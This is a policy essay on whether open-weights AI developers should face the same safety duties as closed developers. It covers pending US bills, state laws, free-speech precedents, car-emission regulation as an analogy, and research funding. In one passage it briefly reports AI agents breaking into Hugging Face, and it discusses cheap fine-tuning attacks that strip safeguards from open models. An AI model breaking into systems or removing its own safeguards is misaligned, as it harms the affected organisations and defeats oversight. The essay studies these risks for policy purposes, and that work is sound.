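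The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Straits Times reports that some officials have considered restricting open-weights models. The bill would protect open-weights developers from an improvised ban based on such a risk, because the Secretary would have to state the facts behind the order and defend it at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

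Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in November. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and a member will have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed by then.

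### Bills that would require approval before release

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for abilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally release a model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

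The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models, so it might decide how the act applied to open weights. The act's basic design suits open weights well, because the NSA would examine the model while the developer still held every copy. The deadline is less suitable, because the developer could release the model if the government didn't finish the process in time. A late review could still lead to changes in a closed service, but not in copies of an open model.

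The bill also requires a review before a developer deploys a substantially modified model. Its effect on open weights depends largely on how the regulations define "substantially modified." If the definition covered every fine-tuned derivative, the NSA would have to review thousands of versions made by people unaware of the requirement. If it covered only expensive changes, it would have the same gap as SB 1047. The NSA could reduce this problem by attacking the original model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

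Senate negotiators have discussed a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. It would also create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

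The duty of care seems to regulate a developer's conduct, so an open-weights developer can meet it. The draft bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. If negotiators kept that scope, most open models would be excluded because they are not capable enough, and a very capable open model would be covered without any special rule.

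The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had separately proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which would give companies a significant say, according to The Straits Times. If closed providers dominated the regulator, they could make account monitoring a standard safeguard, and releasing open weights without it would look negligent.

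An earlier Senate bill from 2025 was almost the reverse of the August exemption. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of models above a very high computing threshold would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model, and the bill counted an open-source release as deployment.

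### Measures aimed at Chinese models

Some proposals that affect open weights target models by country of origin. Gottheimer also introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) on 1 October 2026, with the Republican Nick LaLota. According to MeriTalk, it would ban Chinese-developed open-weights models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the ban as covering Chinese AI models in general.

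This rule applies to federal buyers. It would not require Moonshot to test anything before publishing its next model, and an American company could still run that model for private customers. But a company that built its product on Qwen could lose its federal contracts, even if Qwen had passed every safety test. The rule would not affect an American model with the same weaknesses.

Officials have also accused Chinese developers of breaking American rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said in July that Moonshot had illegally acquired advanced Nvidia chips and improperly extracted data from American models through distillation. The accusations, if true, would justify enforcing chip controls or protecting American companies' models from copying. But they would apply equally to a Chinese developer of closed models, so they don't help decide whether open-weights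 developers should have safety duties.

The FRONTIER Act does not distinguish between developers by nationality. Its definition of a developer covers any entity operating in American interstate or foreign commerce, which could include Moonshot. But collecting a fine from a company with no American offices would be much harder.

### What the states require

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, which resembles Howard's argument for regulating deployment. Neither objection was specific to open weights, although the AI Alliance and others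 had campaigned against the bill partly over open weights.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same computing threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. His first objection to SB 1047 also applies to this law. SB 53 differs mainly in the duties it imposes, with no shutdown requirement and no ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework.

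SB 53 has no exemption for open-weights developers, but its requirement that safety frameworks cover the security of model weights applies only to unreleased weights. The FRONTIER Act borrows much of SB 53's wording, including the definition of deployment, which covers making a model available for modification and copying.

The revenue threshold may still favour some developers that give their models away. A laboratory could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a model, publish it for free, and earn too little to need a safety framework. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents this when a rich parent company owns the laboratory, but not when the money comes from independent investors. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap at a lower revenue threshold, because it counts a developer as large only if it exceeds both the spending threshold and 50 million dollars in revenue.

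New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, has no general exemption for open weights. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to SB 53, including in its thresholds for computation and revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

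The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) groups a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related frontier-safety statutes. This suggests that SB 315 has a similar structure, but it is weak evidence about how the law treats open weights.

The summary names the three laws because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI. Trahan's revised version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues. A state could then require more testing before an open release, while under the original bill it probably couldn't require any outside tests for catastrophic risks.

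### Is publishing weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution could limit all of these measures. If model weights are speech, a law that requires government permission to publish them is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before the speech is published. American courts rarely allow prior restraints.

The closest precedents concern encryption software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The panel stressed that it was not holding that all software is expressive. The court then withdrew the opinion to hear the case again, and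 the government relaxed its rules before the judges decided.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected. But courts can still bar the publication of protected code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

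Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code. A programmer can read Bernstein's code and learn how his method works, but nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers, and no person chose them individually. However, researchers study weights using software, and a laboratory that publishes a model is sharing a scientific result. A court could accept that publishing weights is speech and still follow *Corley*, reasoning that the government wants to stop the model from helping people make weapons. Courts have had little reason to decide the question because American law has not generally forbidden developers to publish weights.

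The free-speech claim is strongest against a law like the American AI Security Act, which would make publication depend on the NSA's approval. It is weaker against a duty to test a model and report the results, which leaves the developer free to publish. Reporting duties raise a separate free-speech problem because they compel companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. A developer might use that ruling against SB 53, although a report on test results is more factual than one on contested categories such as hate speech. Closed developers could make the same argument, so it doesn't justify exempting only those who publish their weights.

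## Would equal requirements push developers to find safety methods that work?

Some supporters of equal requirements argue that, besides blocking dangerous releases, they would lead to better safety methods. If developers have to make capable open models safe before publishing them, the argument goes, they will put money and talent into finding out how. Car regulation has had this effect, though it worked much better for exhaust fumes than for airbags or electric cars. AI developers can also avoid this work more easily than carmakers could, by keeping a model closed.

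Özcan and colleagues describe several early defences for open models, such as training against tampering, and warn that developers may underuse them without greater incentives, clearer norms or more support for safety research. The incentive argument runs like this:

1. Under a limit on remaining risk, a developer may publish a capable model's weights only if it can keep the risk low.
2. Publishing is valuable, because it brings users, prestige and customers for paid services.
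3. A method that makes publication safe enough is therefore worth the difference between publishing and whatever the developer would do otherwise.
4. The developer will invest in research if that difference, multiplied by the chance of success, is greater than the cost.
5. If the law exempts open models, the developer can publish with or without the method, so the method loses this value. A developer that wants to avoid safety duties also gains a reason to publish.

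The last step is slightly too strong, since a developer may want a safer model anyway to protect its reputation or please its customers, though those motives exist with or without an exemption.

The argument is strongest when the requirement is a limit on remaining risk. Requiring the same tests of every developer doesn't by itself reward one for making a model safer, and if the rules prescribe a list of safeguards, a developer gets no credit for a new method that isn't on it. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, make a similar distinction for pollution rules. A performance standard sets a level and lets firms find the cheapest way to reach it, while a technology standard prescribes the equipment and gives firms little reason to improve on it.

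### What a safety method is worth to a developer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth 50 million dollars to its developer as an open release and 30 million as a closed one. The law forbids the open release unless the developer finds a method that keeps the risk under the limit. Research on a method costs 5 million dollars and succeeds with probability $p$. Success is worth the difference of 20 million, so the developer should invest if

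$$p \times (50 - 30) > 5, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > 0.25.$$

With a 50 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 10 million, so the developer pays for the research. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected gain is 4 million, less than the research costs, so the developer closes the model instead.

The result depends as much on the alternative as on the science. In the table, the open release stays at 50 million and the research at 5 million.

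| The developer's alternative to a safe open release | Value of success | Expected gain at 50% | Expected gain at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed release worth 30 million | 20 million | 10 million: invests | 4 million: closes the model |
| A closed release worth 42 million | 8 million | 4 million: closes the model | 1.6 million: closes the model |
| No release at all | 50 million | 25 million: invests | 10 million: invests |
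| An exempt open release worth 50 million | Nothing | Nothing: publishes as it is | Nothing: publishes as it is |

A requirement leads a developer to research safety methods only if the research is likely enough to succeed and the developer's alternatives are bad enough. If the developer closes the model instead, the law may still prevent a lot of harm, but it doesn't produce a safe open model.

The developer also has to believe that the rule will last. If there is a chance $q$ that the government drops the rule before the release date, the expected gain from research shrinks to $p \times (1-q) \times 20$ million. With $p$ at 50 per cent and $q$ at 60 per cent, the expected gain is 4 million again, so the developer does better by waiting than by investing.

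An exemption can also lead developers to release models openly that they would otherwise have kept closed. Suppose another developer could earn 30 million dollars from a closed release or 22 million from an open one, and meeting the safety requirements costs 10 million. If the requirements apply to both, the developer keeps the model closed and earns 20 million instead of 12 million. If open models are exempt, it releases the model openly and earns 22 million instead of 20 million.

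### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines a technology-forcing standard as an emissions limit that firms must meet by a set date, using technology that works in experiments or pilot projects but isn't yet ready for widespread commercial use. The best-known example is the American Clean Air Act of 1970.

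Regulators had earlier tried waiting for the technology. When a Los Angeles County supervisor wanted to require emission controls on cars in the 1950s, the county's lawyers told him that he couldn't until somebody had put a satisfactory device on the market. The objection that the law shouldn't require open-weights developers to use safeguards that don't exist yet is similar. But the lawyers' condition also gave carmakers a reason not to develop a device, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls.

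Congress set the standard first, requiring new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) by the 1975 model year than the 1970 limits allowed, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides by 1976 than cars had emitted in 1971. The new limits were 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. Carmakers said they couldn't meet them. Their trade association told the Senate that manufacturers would have to shut down, and Lee Iacocca of Ford called the bill a threat to the entire American economy, according to quotations collected by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that tracks such industry warnings, in *Clean Air Act of 1970*.

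The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the 1975 limits by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology wasn't available. Five manufacturers applied in 1972, and the agency refused. The dispute reached a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, and its opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) describes the evidence. Manufacturers and their suppliers had reported on about 500 test vehicles, of which only one had met the limits. Nobody had driven any of them for the 50,000 miles that the controls had to last. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded that the technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger companies might meet the limits under certain conditions. The EPA had adjusted the companies' data using a series of assumptions and predicted that the companies could comply.

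The judges had serious doubts about those assumptions. They also thought wrongly refusing a delay would be worse than wrongly granting one, partly because backing down later could hurt the company that was ahead. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If the EPA refused the delay and then relaxed the limits at the last minute because General Motors couldn't meet them, Ford would already have tooled up to build cars that ran cleaner but drove worse. The judges didn't believe the government would shut the industry down, since about one American job in seven depended on cars.

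The court sent the case back to the EPA rather than ordering the suspension itself, according to ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The agency issued a new decision that April and replaced the 1975 limits with looser interim ones. Congress later delayed the full hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits until 1981. It also raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

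Even the weakened rule changed cars quickly. No new car in the 1974 model year had a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. In the 1975 model year, about 81 per cent had one for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. According to a 1975 account in the Congressional Record, the interim limits had achieved 83 per cent of the final goal. By 1981 most new cars had more advanced equipment, mainly "three-way" converters that also removed nitrogen oxides. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, calculate that new American vehicles now emit over 99 per cent less pollution per mile than when standards began in 1967.

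So the carmakers were right that they couldn't meet every limit on time, but wrong that the attempt would ruin them. A report published by the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, found that the new equipment was expensive but hardly affected total car sales.

It is harder to show that the law caused the inventions, because chemists already knew how catalysts worked and California was also pressing carmakers. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that the technology would have arrived more slowly without the state's pressure. Lee and colleagues looked for an effect in patents on emission controls from 1970 to 1998. Carmakers and their suppliers both patented more as the cost of compliance rose in the early 1970s and early 1990s, when Congress tightened the rules most. The link disappeared or reversed after Congress granted the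 long delay in 1977. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the companies had taken the money for this work from other research, but the timing fits the incentive argument well.

### Airbags and electric cars

American regulators tried a similar rule for car safety in the same year, with a worse result. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, compare the two rules. In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically by July 1973, and everyone else in the car a year later. General Motors ordered 100,000 airbag sensor systems but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then gave up. Ford preferred a much simpler approved alternative, a device that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. Airbags became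 standard equipment only from 1988, when Chrysler put them in all its American-built cars.

The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave think credible enforcement explains the difference. The EPA could postpone its limits by only one year, and a longer delay required an act of Congress, whereas the safety agency could delay its own rule. Lee and colleagues consider that explanation incomplete because it leaves out how hard the technology was to build. They say regulators need to know enough about the possible technologies and the industry's ability to innovate to set a standard that is demanding but achievable. They also find that safety rules increased patenting on airbags, so even a rule that missed its deadline by 15 years may have helped.

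California's zero-emission vehicle mandate tested a more ambitious version of the idea. *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* recounts that in September 1990 the Air Resources Board required 2 per cent of the new vehicles large carmakers sold in the state to produce no exhaust emissions from 1998, rising to 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. In practice that meant electric cars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars*, the regulators seemed more confident in the carmakers' ingenuity than the carmakers were.

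This time the carmakers' doubts were better founded. The board reviewed the mandate every two years and repeatedly weakened it. It dropped the 2 per cent requirement for 1998, and in 2001 it halved the already reduced 2003 requirement to 2 per cent of sales. WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) described this as an admission that batteries were still too expensive and performed too poorly. Plug-in cars passed 10 per cent of Californian sales only in 2021, 18 years after the original date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will California’s second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022).

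The mandate still had useful side effects. PPIC, a California research institute, credits it with helping to put thousands of extremely clean vehicles on the road by 2007, though by very different means than its creators intended. Lee and colleagues give hybrids as an example. A strict rule for open-weights models might also have benefits that nobody planned, but a legislature can't count on them.

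Several conditions seem to separate the catalytic converter from the other two cases. A working version existed in the laboratory, and carmakers could fit it to ordinary cars that people already wanted to buy, whereas the electric car needed better batteries and customers. Regulators could measure success in grams per mile, and carmakers could not easily get a delay. Lead ruins catalysts, so the government also ensured that petrol stations sold unleaded fuel, which carmakers couldn't have done alone.

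### How an AI developer's position differs

A developer that can't make an open model safe can usually sell access to a closed one, an alternative that carmakers lacked. If Ford had failed to certify its 1975 cars, it could have sold none of them in the United States, which corresponds to the row in the table with no release at all. The open-weights developer faces a smaller threat, so the same rule creates less pressure for research. The threat is also more believable, because a government can forbid one company to publish one file without closing an industry. The developer can still publish the weights later if somebody finds a method, so keeping a model closed can be a temporary reprieve like the one-year suspension that carmakers got.

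Foreign developers may be able to ignore the requirements. Honda had to meet American emissions limits to sell cars in America, and it developed a cleaner engine that met the interim limits without a catalytic converter. A laboratory in China can put a model on the internet without going through customs. If it has no American business to lose, an American requirement gives it almost no reason to invest in safety research. A company that wants to sell cloud services abroad is easier to influence.

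The chance of success depends on the type of danger. For dangerous biology, filtering the training data works in experiments and costs little, but nobody has shown that it works in a leading commercial model, which is roughly the stage the catalytic converter had reached around 1970. No comparable prototype exists for hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. More generally, Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether developers can make open models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse, since an attack that takes thousands of training steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A strict limit would therefore probably encourage research on removing biological knowledge, but where hacking ability is the problem, it would mostly lead developers to release closed models.

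The timing of a requirement also matters. A carmaker needed about two years to prepare a new model for production and could keep improving its exhaust system during that time. An AI developer has to filter the data before training begins, and Casper and colleagues warn that it may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and then have to start again. A requirement announced a few months before release would come too late for filtering, the most promising method, and the developer would have to choose between releasing the model with a hurried fix and keeping it closed.

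The greatest difference may be in measurement. The EPA had a test procedure, emission limits in grams and a requirement that emission controls last 50,000 miles. Researchers have no agreed procedure for measuring how well a safeguard survives tampering, and a safeguard that withstands one attack may fail against another. Casper and colleagues fear that without common tests, developers will use superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations but achieve little else. Companies can game even a good test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

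The emission controls of the early 1970s reduced cars' fuel economy and made them unpleasant to drive, and the National Research Council reports that this encouraged people to tamper with the controls. Users of an open model have the same reason to disable its safeguards if they make it refuse ordinary requests. A safety method that leaves the model just as useful would at least give honest users no reason to disable the method.

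### Who has paid for open-weights safety research so far

No major safety method for open-weights models clearly resulted from a legal duty. The work has come from public bodies, non-profits, universities, and companies following their own policies.

The data-filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues came mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most of the researchers on Casper and colleagues' survey work for universities, public institutes or non-profits. They describe research on safeguards specific to open weights as limited, which is some evidence that companies haven't had much reason to pay for it.

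OpenAI's attack on its own gpt-oss models is the most important contribution from a company that publishes weights. Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI delayed the release, citing safety concerns, and stress that the testing was voluntary. OpenAI therefore ran the tests because of an internal policy, perhaps with some attention to the European duties that took effect in the month of the release.

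Anthropic had a commercial reason to research removable modules with AE Studio, because the modules would let it sell different versions of a closed model to different customers. The research could therefore benefit the company even if nobody published a model built that way.

It is too early to judge whether legal duties will do better. Carmakers patented the most one to three years before new limits took effect. European enforcement started in August 2026, so a response from AI developers might already have been visible in 2025. But of the 2025 releases in the survey by Casper and colleagues, only gpt-oss had reported tests of a deliberately modified version, which suggests that the law had not yet changed much. Europe's duties are also vague about how much a safeguard must withstand, so they are a weak test of the incentive argument.

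### Have rules made developers close or withhold their models?

Meta is the example people are most likely to cite. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues described it as consistently in favour of open weights, and it had published the weights of its most advanced models, Llama 4. In 2026 it did not publish the weights of its next flagship, Muse Spark, and in October it published only a modified version of a later release.

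Regulation doesn't explain well why Meta switched to a closed release for Muse Spark. The Californian and European rules for the most capable models apply to open and closed releases alike, so closing the model did not free Meta from them. The European code of practice does expect sturdier safeguards in a downloadable model, but Meta refused to sign it. Commercial motives are a simpler explanation. Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations, and a company spending heavily to catch up has good reason not to give the result to its competitors. Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance. Fear of future rules or lawsuits may have played a part, but nothing Meta has published shows how much.

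There is better evidence that developers withhold models from particular regions. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the European Union, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The Llama 3.2 licence then barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions. But the dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training, not about safety tests. The exclusion didn't make the models safer, and Europeans could still find copies. This suggests that a regional rule may lead a developer to change its licence rather than its model, at least if the region is a small part of its market.

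Developers that comply only on paper are harder to detect, because a developer that did thorough work may also publish a thin report. When Meta released Llama 4, it published no assessment of the models against its own safety framework, and the framework did not commit it to publishing one. That framework was voluntary, but a law requiring one could have the same result if nobody checks what the company did. If a developer says only that it selected its training data for safety, an outsider can't tell whether it removed a whole field of dangerous knowledge or a few offensive websites.

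There is no documented case of a developer publishing weights to escape a safety duty, but the existing exemptions give developers little reason to do so. Europe's exemption doesn't cover the serious duties, and the American one applies to tests that were voluntary anyway. If a government made testing mandatory only for closed models, developers would have a much stronger incentive to publish weights to avoid it.

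### Grants, prizes and government contracts

A government could also pay for safety methods directly. In the invented example with a 20 per cent chance of success, the developer expects to gain 4 million dollars from research that costs 5 million, so a payment of just over 1 million would make the research worthwhile. Under an exemption the method is worth nothing to the developer, so the payment would have to cover the full 5 million.

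| Way of paying | Amount needed under an equal limit | Amount needed under an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, paid in advance | Just over 1 million | At least the full 5 million |
| Prize, paid only for success | Just over 5 million | Just over 25 million |
| Extra profit from contracts reserved for developers that have the method | Just over 5 million | Just over 25 million |

Under the limit, for example, the developer enters for a prize of $P$ million if $0.2 \times (20 + P) > 5$, so $P$ has to be more than 5. Under the exemption, the developer enters only if $0.2 \times P > 5$, so $P$ has to be more than 25.

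Grants suit early research with poor odds. They can also fund research that would benefit several developers but that none would pay for alone, a problem that a requirement leaves unsolved. If research costs 5 million dollars and the resulting method is worth 4 million to each of three developers, they would gain 12 million together, but each would lose money by funding it alone. A public funder can pay once and let everyone use the result, as happened when O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering method. Similarly, Özcan and colleagues give public and philanthropic funders a central role because they think the task is too complex for any single organisation. But grants don't oblige developers to use what the researchers find, and developers are less likely to use it if it makes a model slightly worse at something customers want.

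With a prize, the government doesn't have to guess which laboratory will succeed, but someone has to define success. There is no agreed test of tamper resistance, so a team could win by resisting only the attacks that the judges tried. The government could hold back part of the money for a year and invite other researchers to break the winning method. This would have been useful for one tamper-resistant training method, which two later teams found much weaker than its inventors had reported. Small teams may also be unable to pay for the research before they know whether they will win.

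Government contracts have the advantage of making the developer put the method into a real product. But customers mostly pay for protection that benefits them. Özcan and colleagues mention Guardian, a commercial tool that scans models for backdoors and other weaknesses and has found problems in thousands of models on Hugging Face. A business that runs an open model benefits directly from such a scan, but it gains very little if the model also refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. A government that wants this second kind of protection would therefore have to require it in its contracts. Unless the contract covered all the developer's releases, the developer could sell a protected version to the government and publish an unprotected one for everybody else.

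Economists often prefer a tax to any of these because it rewards a firm for every further reduction in harm, not just for reaching a limit. Jacobsen and colleagues consider such a tax on exhaust fumes technologically infeasible, which is why most countries use standards instead. A tax would be even harder to apply to open-weights models, since nobody can measure the harm that strangers do with their copies.

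Governments can combine funding with a requirement, and may have to when the odds of success are poor. American car regulation relied on specialist catalyst suppliers as well as pressure from Congress. For open-weights models, public money could pay for shared tampering tests, which no single developer has much reason to build. A limit based on those tests would then give developers a reason to use whatever methods pass them.

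## Do the benefits of open weights or the costs of regulation justify an exemption?

Open-weights developers can meet most safety requirements, but they might still deserve an exemption if their models do enough good or the requirements do enough damage. Supporters of open weights make both claims, but mostly to argue against bans, and an argument against banning open models doesn't automatically support leaving them untested.

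### The industry letter of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and some American officials began discussing restrictions on Chinese open models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter defending open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a version of the letter with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the same letter with more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the non-profit EleutherAI, but not Anthropic.

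The signatories make four main claims. Open weights strengthen competition, because many companies can build on an advanced model without training one. They give customers control over their own data and free them from depending on one provider. They let a broad community find and fix faults, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. And they help defenders, who need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

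The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control at release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights or place "premature restrictions" on them. They don't ask for an exemption from testing, and they count rigorous evaluation among the advantages of openness. But they also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A regulator who took that literally would wait until people had already downloaded the model and harmed someone with it.

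Start-ups had sent a similar letter two days earlier. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weights models in their products. The signatories warned that denying founders models available abroad would "entrench incumbents". Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes what appears to be the same letter as asking for continued access "with proportionate safeguards", which suggests the signatories accepted some safeguards.

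Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the companies opposing a ban have business reasons to do so. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Replit builds products on other companies' models and wants those models to be cheap. OpenAI may fear that the government will decide which models it can offer. MacCarthy thinks the industry campaign was right about bans but "overshot its mark" and helped bring about the August exemption.

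### Competition, control and outside scrutiny

Open weights lower prices. The Manhattan Institute explains that any company with servers can host an open-weights model, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Requiring a safety test before release wouldn't change this, because the hosts wouldn't pay for it. Prices would rise only if the rules kept many developers from publishing their weights, which is a reason to set the capability threshold carefully.

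The case for customer control became stronger in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A French hospital running a downloaded model would have kept its access throughout. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any enterprise could download and run regardless of borders, Lawfare reports.

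A hospital gets this independence from any model it has downloaded, whether or not the developer tested the model first. A duty that continues after release, such as a requirement that the developer be able to disable every copy, would take that independence away. Customer control is therefore a reason to lighten developers' duties after release, but not their duties before it.

Outside scrutiny is valuable too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But if outsiders find a dangerous fault after release, nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded. Giving researchers access before release would provide some of the same scrutiny while the developer can still act on it. Governments could also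 pay for computing time and shared evaluation tools, both of which the July letter's signatories request.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The best evidence for the claim about defenders is an incident the letter doesn't mention. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face staff asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. Its safeguards flagged the request as a hacking attempt and blocked it. According to Just Security, the staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and got the analysis they needed.

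So a safeguard meant to stop attackers can also obstruct defenders when they urgently need help. This is a reason to be careful about requiring open models to refuse questions on hacking, but it doesn't justify leaving GLM-5.2 untested, because a test for dangerous abilities would not have made the model any less useful to Hugging Face.

Closed providers can also give trusted defenders a less restricted service. In late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. But a small company that discovers a break-in is unlikely to be on such a list, and the June approval excluded foreign organisations. Open models help defenders who have not been approved in advance.

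Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His example is again someone using a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon faster than anyone can respond. In the post Anthropic published, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, as evidence that defence would take years even in the best case.

To illustrate his point, suppose a published model lets attackers cause 10 extra units of harm a month until defenders have finished responding. The total is 10 units if the response is a software patch that takes one month, but 240 if it is a vaccine that takes two years. The same model may help defenders design the vaccine, but they still need trials and factories.

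The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* counters that a lack of written information is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. In its account, an attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and has to get past purchase controls and the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss fit this argument fairly well, since the modified model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. But practical skill depends partly on good advice, which later models may be better at giving, and screening works only where companies do it.

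Neither side has measured whether open models help attackers or defenders more. The signatories assert that open models broaden defence, and Amodei reasons from one example, though he does propose testing. The tests would measure only how much the models help attackers. Anyone who believes defenders gain more should still want them, since a good result would be the best evidence for that belief. The defence argument supports early access for defenders, and perhaps lighter rules on refusing hacking requests, but it doesn't support exempting developers from tests that would help show whether the argument is true.

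### Marginal risk

Another argument for exemption is that an open release changes little if people can already do the same things with other tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of closed models or existing technology such as search engines. They also want assessors to consider existing defences and how easily people could defend against any new risks.

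If $E$ stands for the tools people already have, $m$ for the new model and $R$ for the harm people could cause with a given set of tools, the marginal risk is

$$R(E \cup \{m\}) - R(E).$$

Suppose the existing tools allow 40 units of harm a year. A new model that only matches the best open model might raise this to 41, so its marginal risk is 1 unit. A model that clearly outperforms all the existing tools might raise it to 90, so its marginal risk is 50 units. A government could reasonably require a short comparison from the first developer and full tests from the second. An exemption for open weights would treat the two releases alike, even though nobody can tell which kind a release is without testing it.

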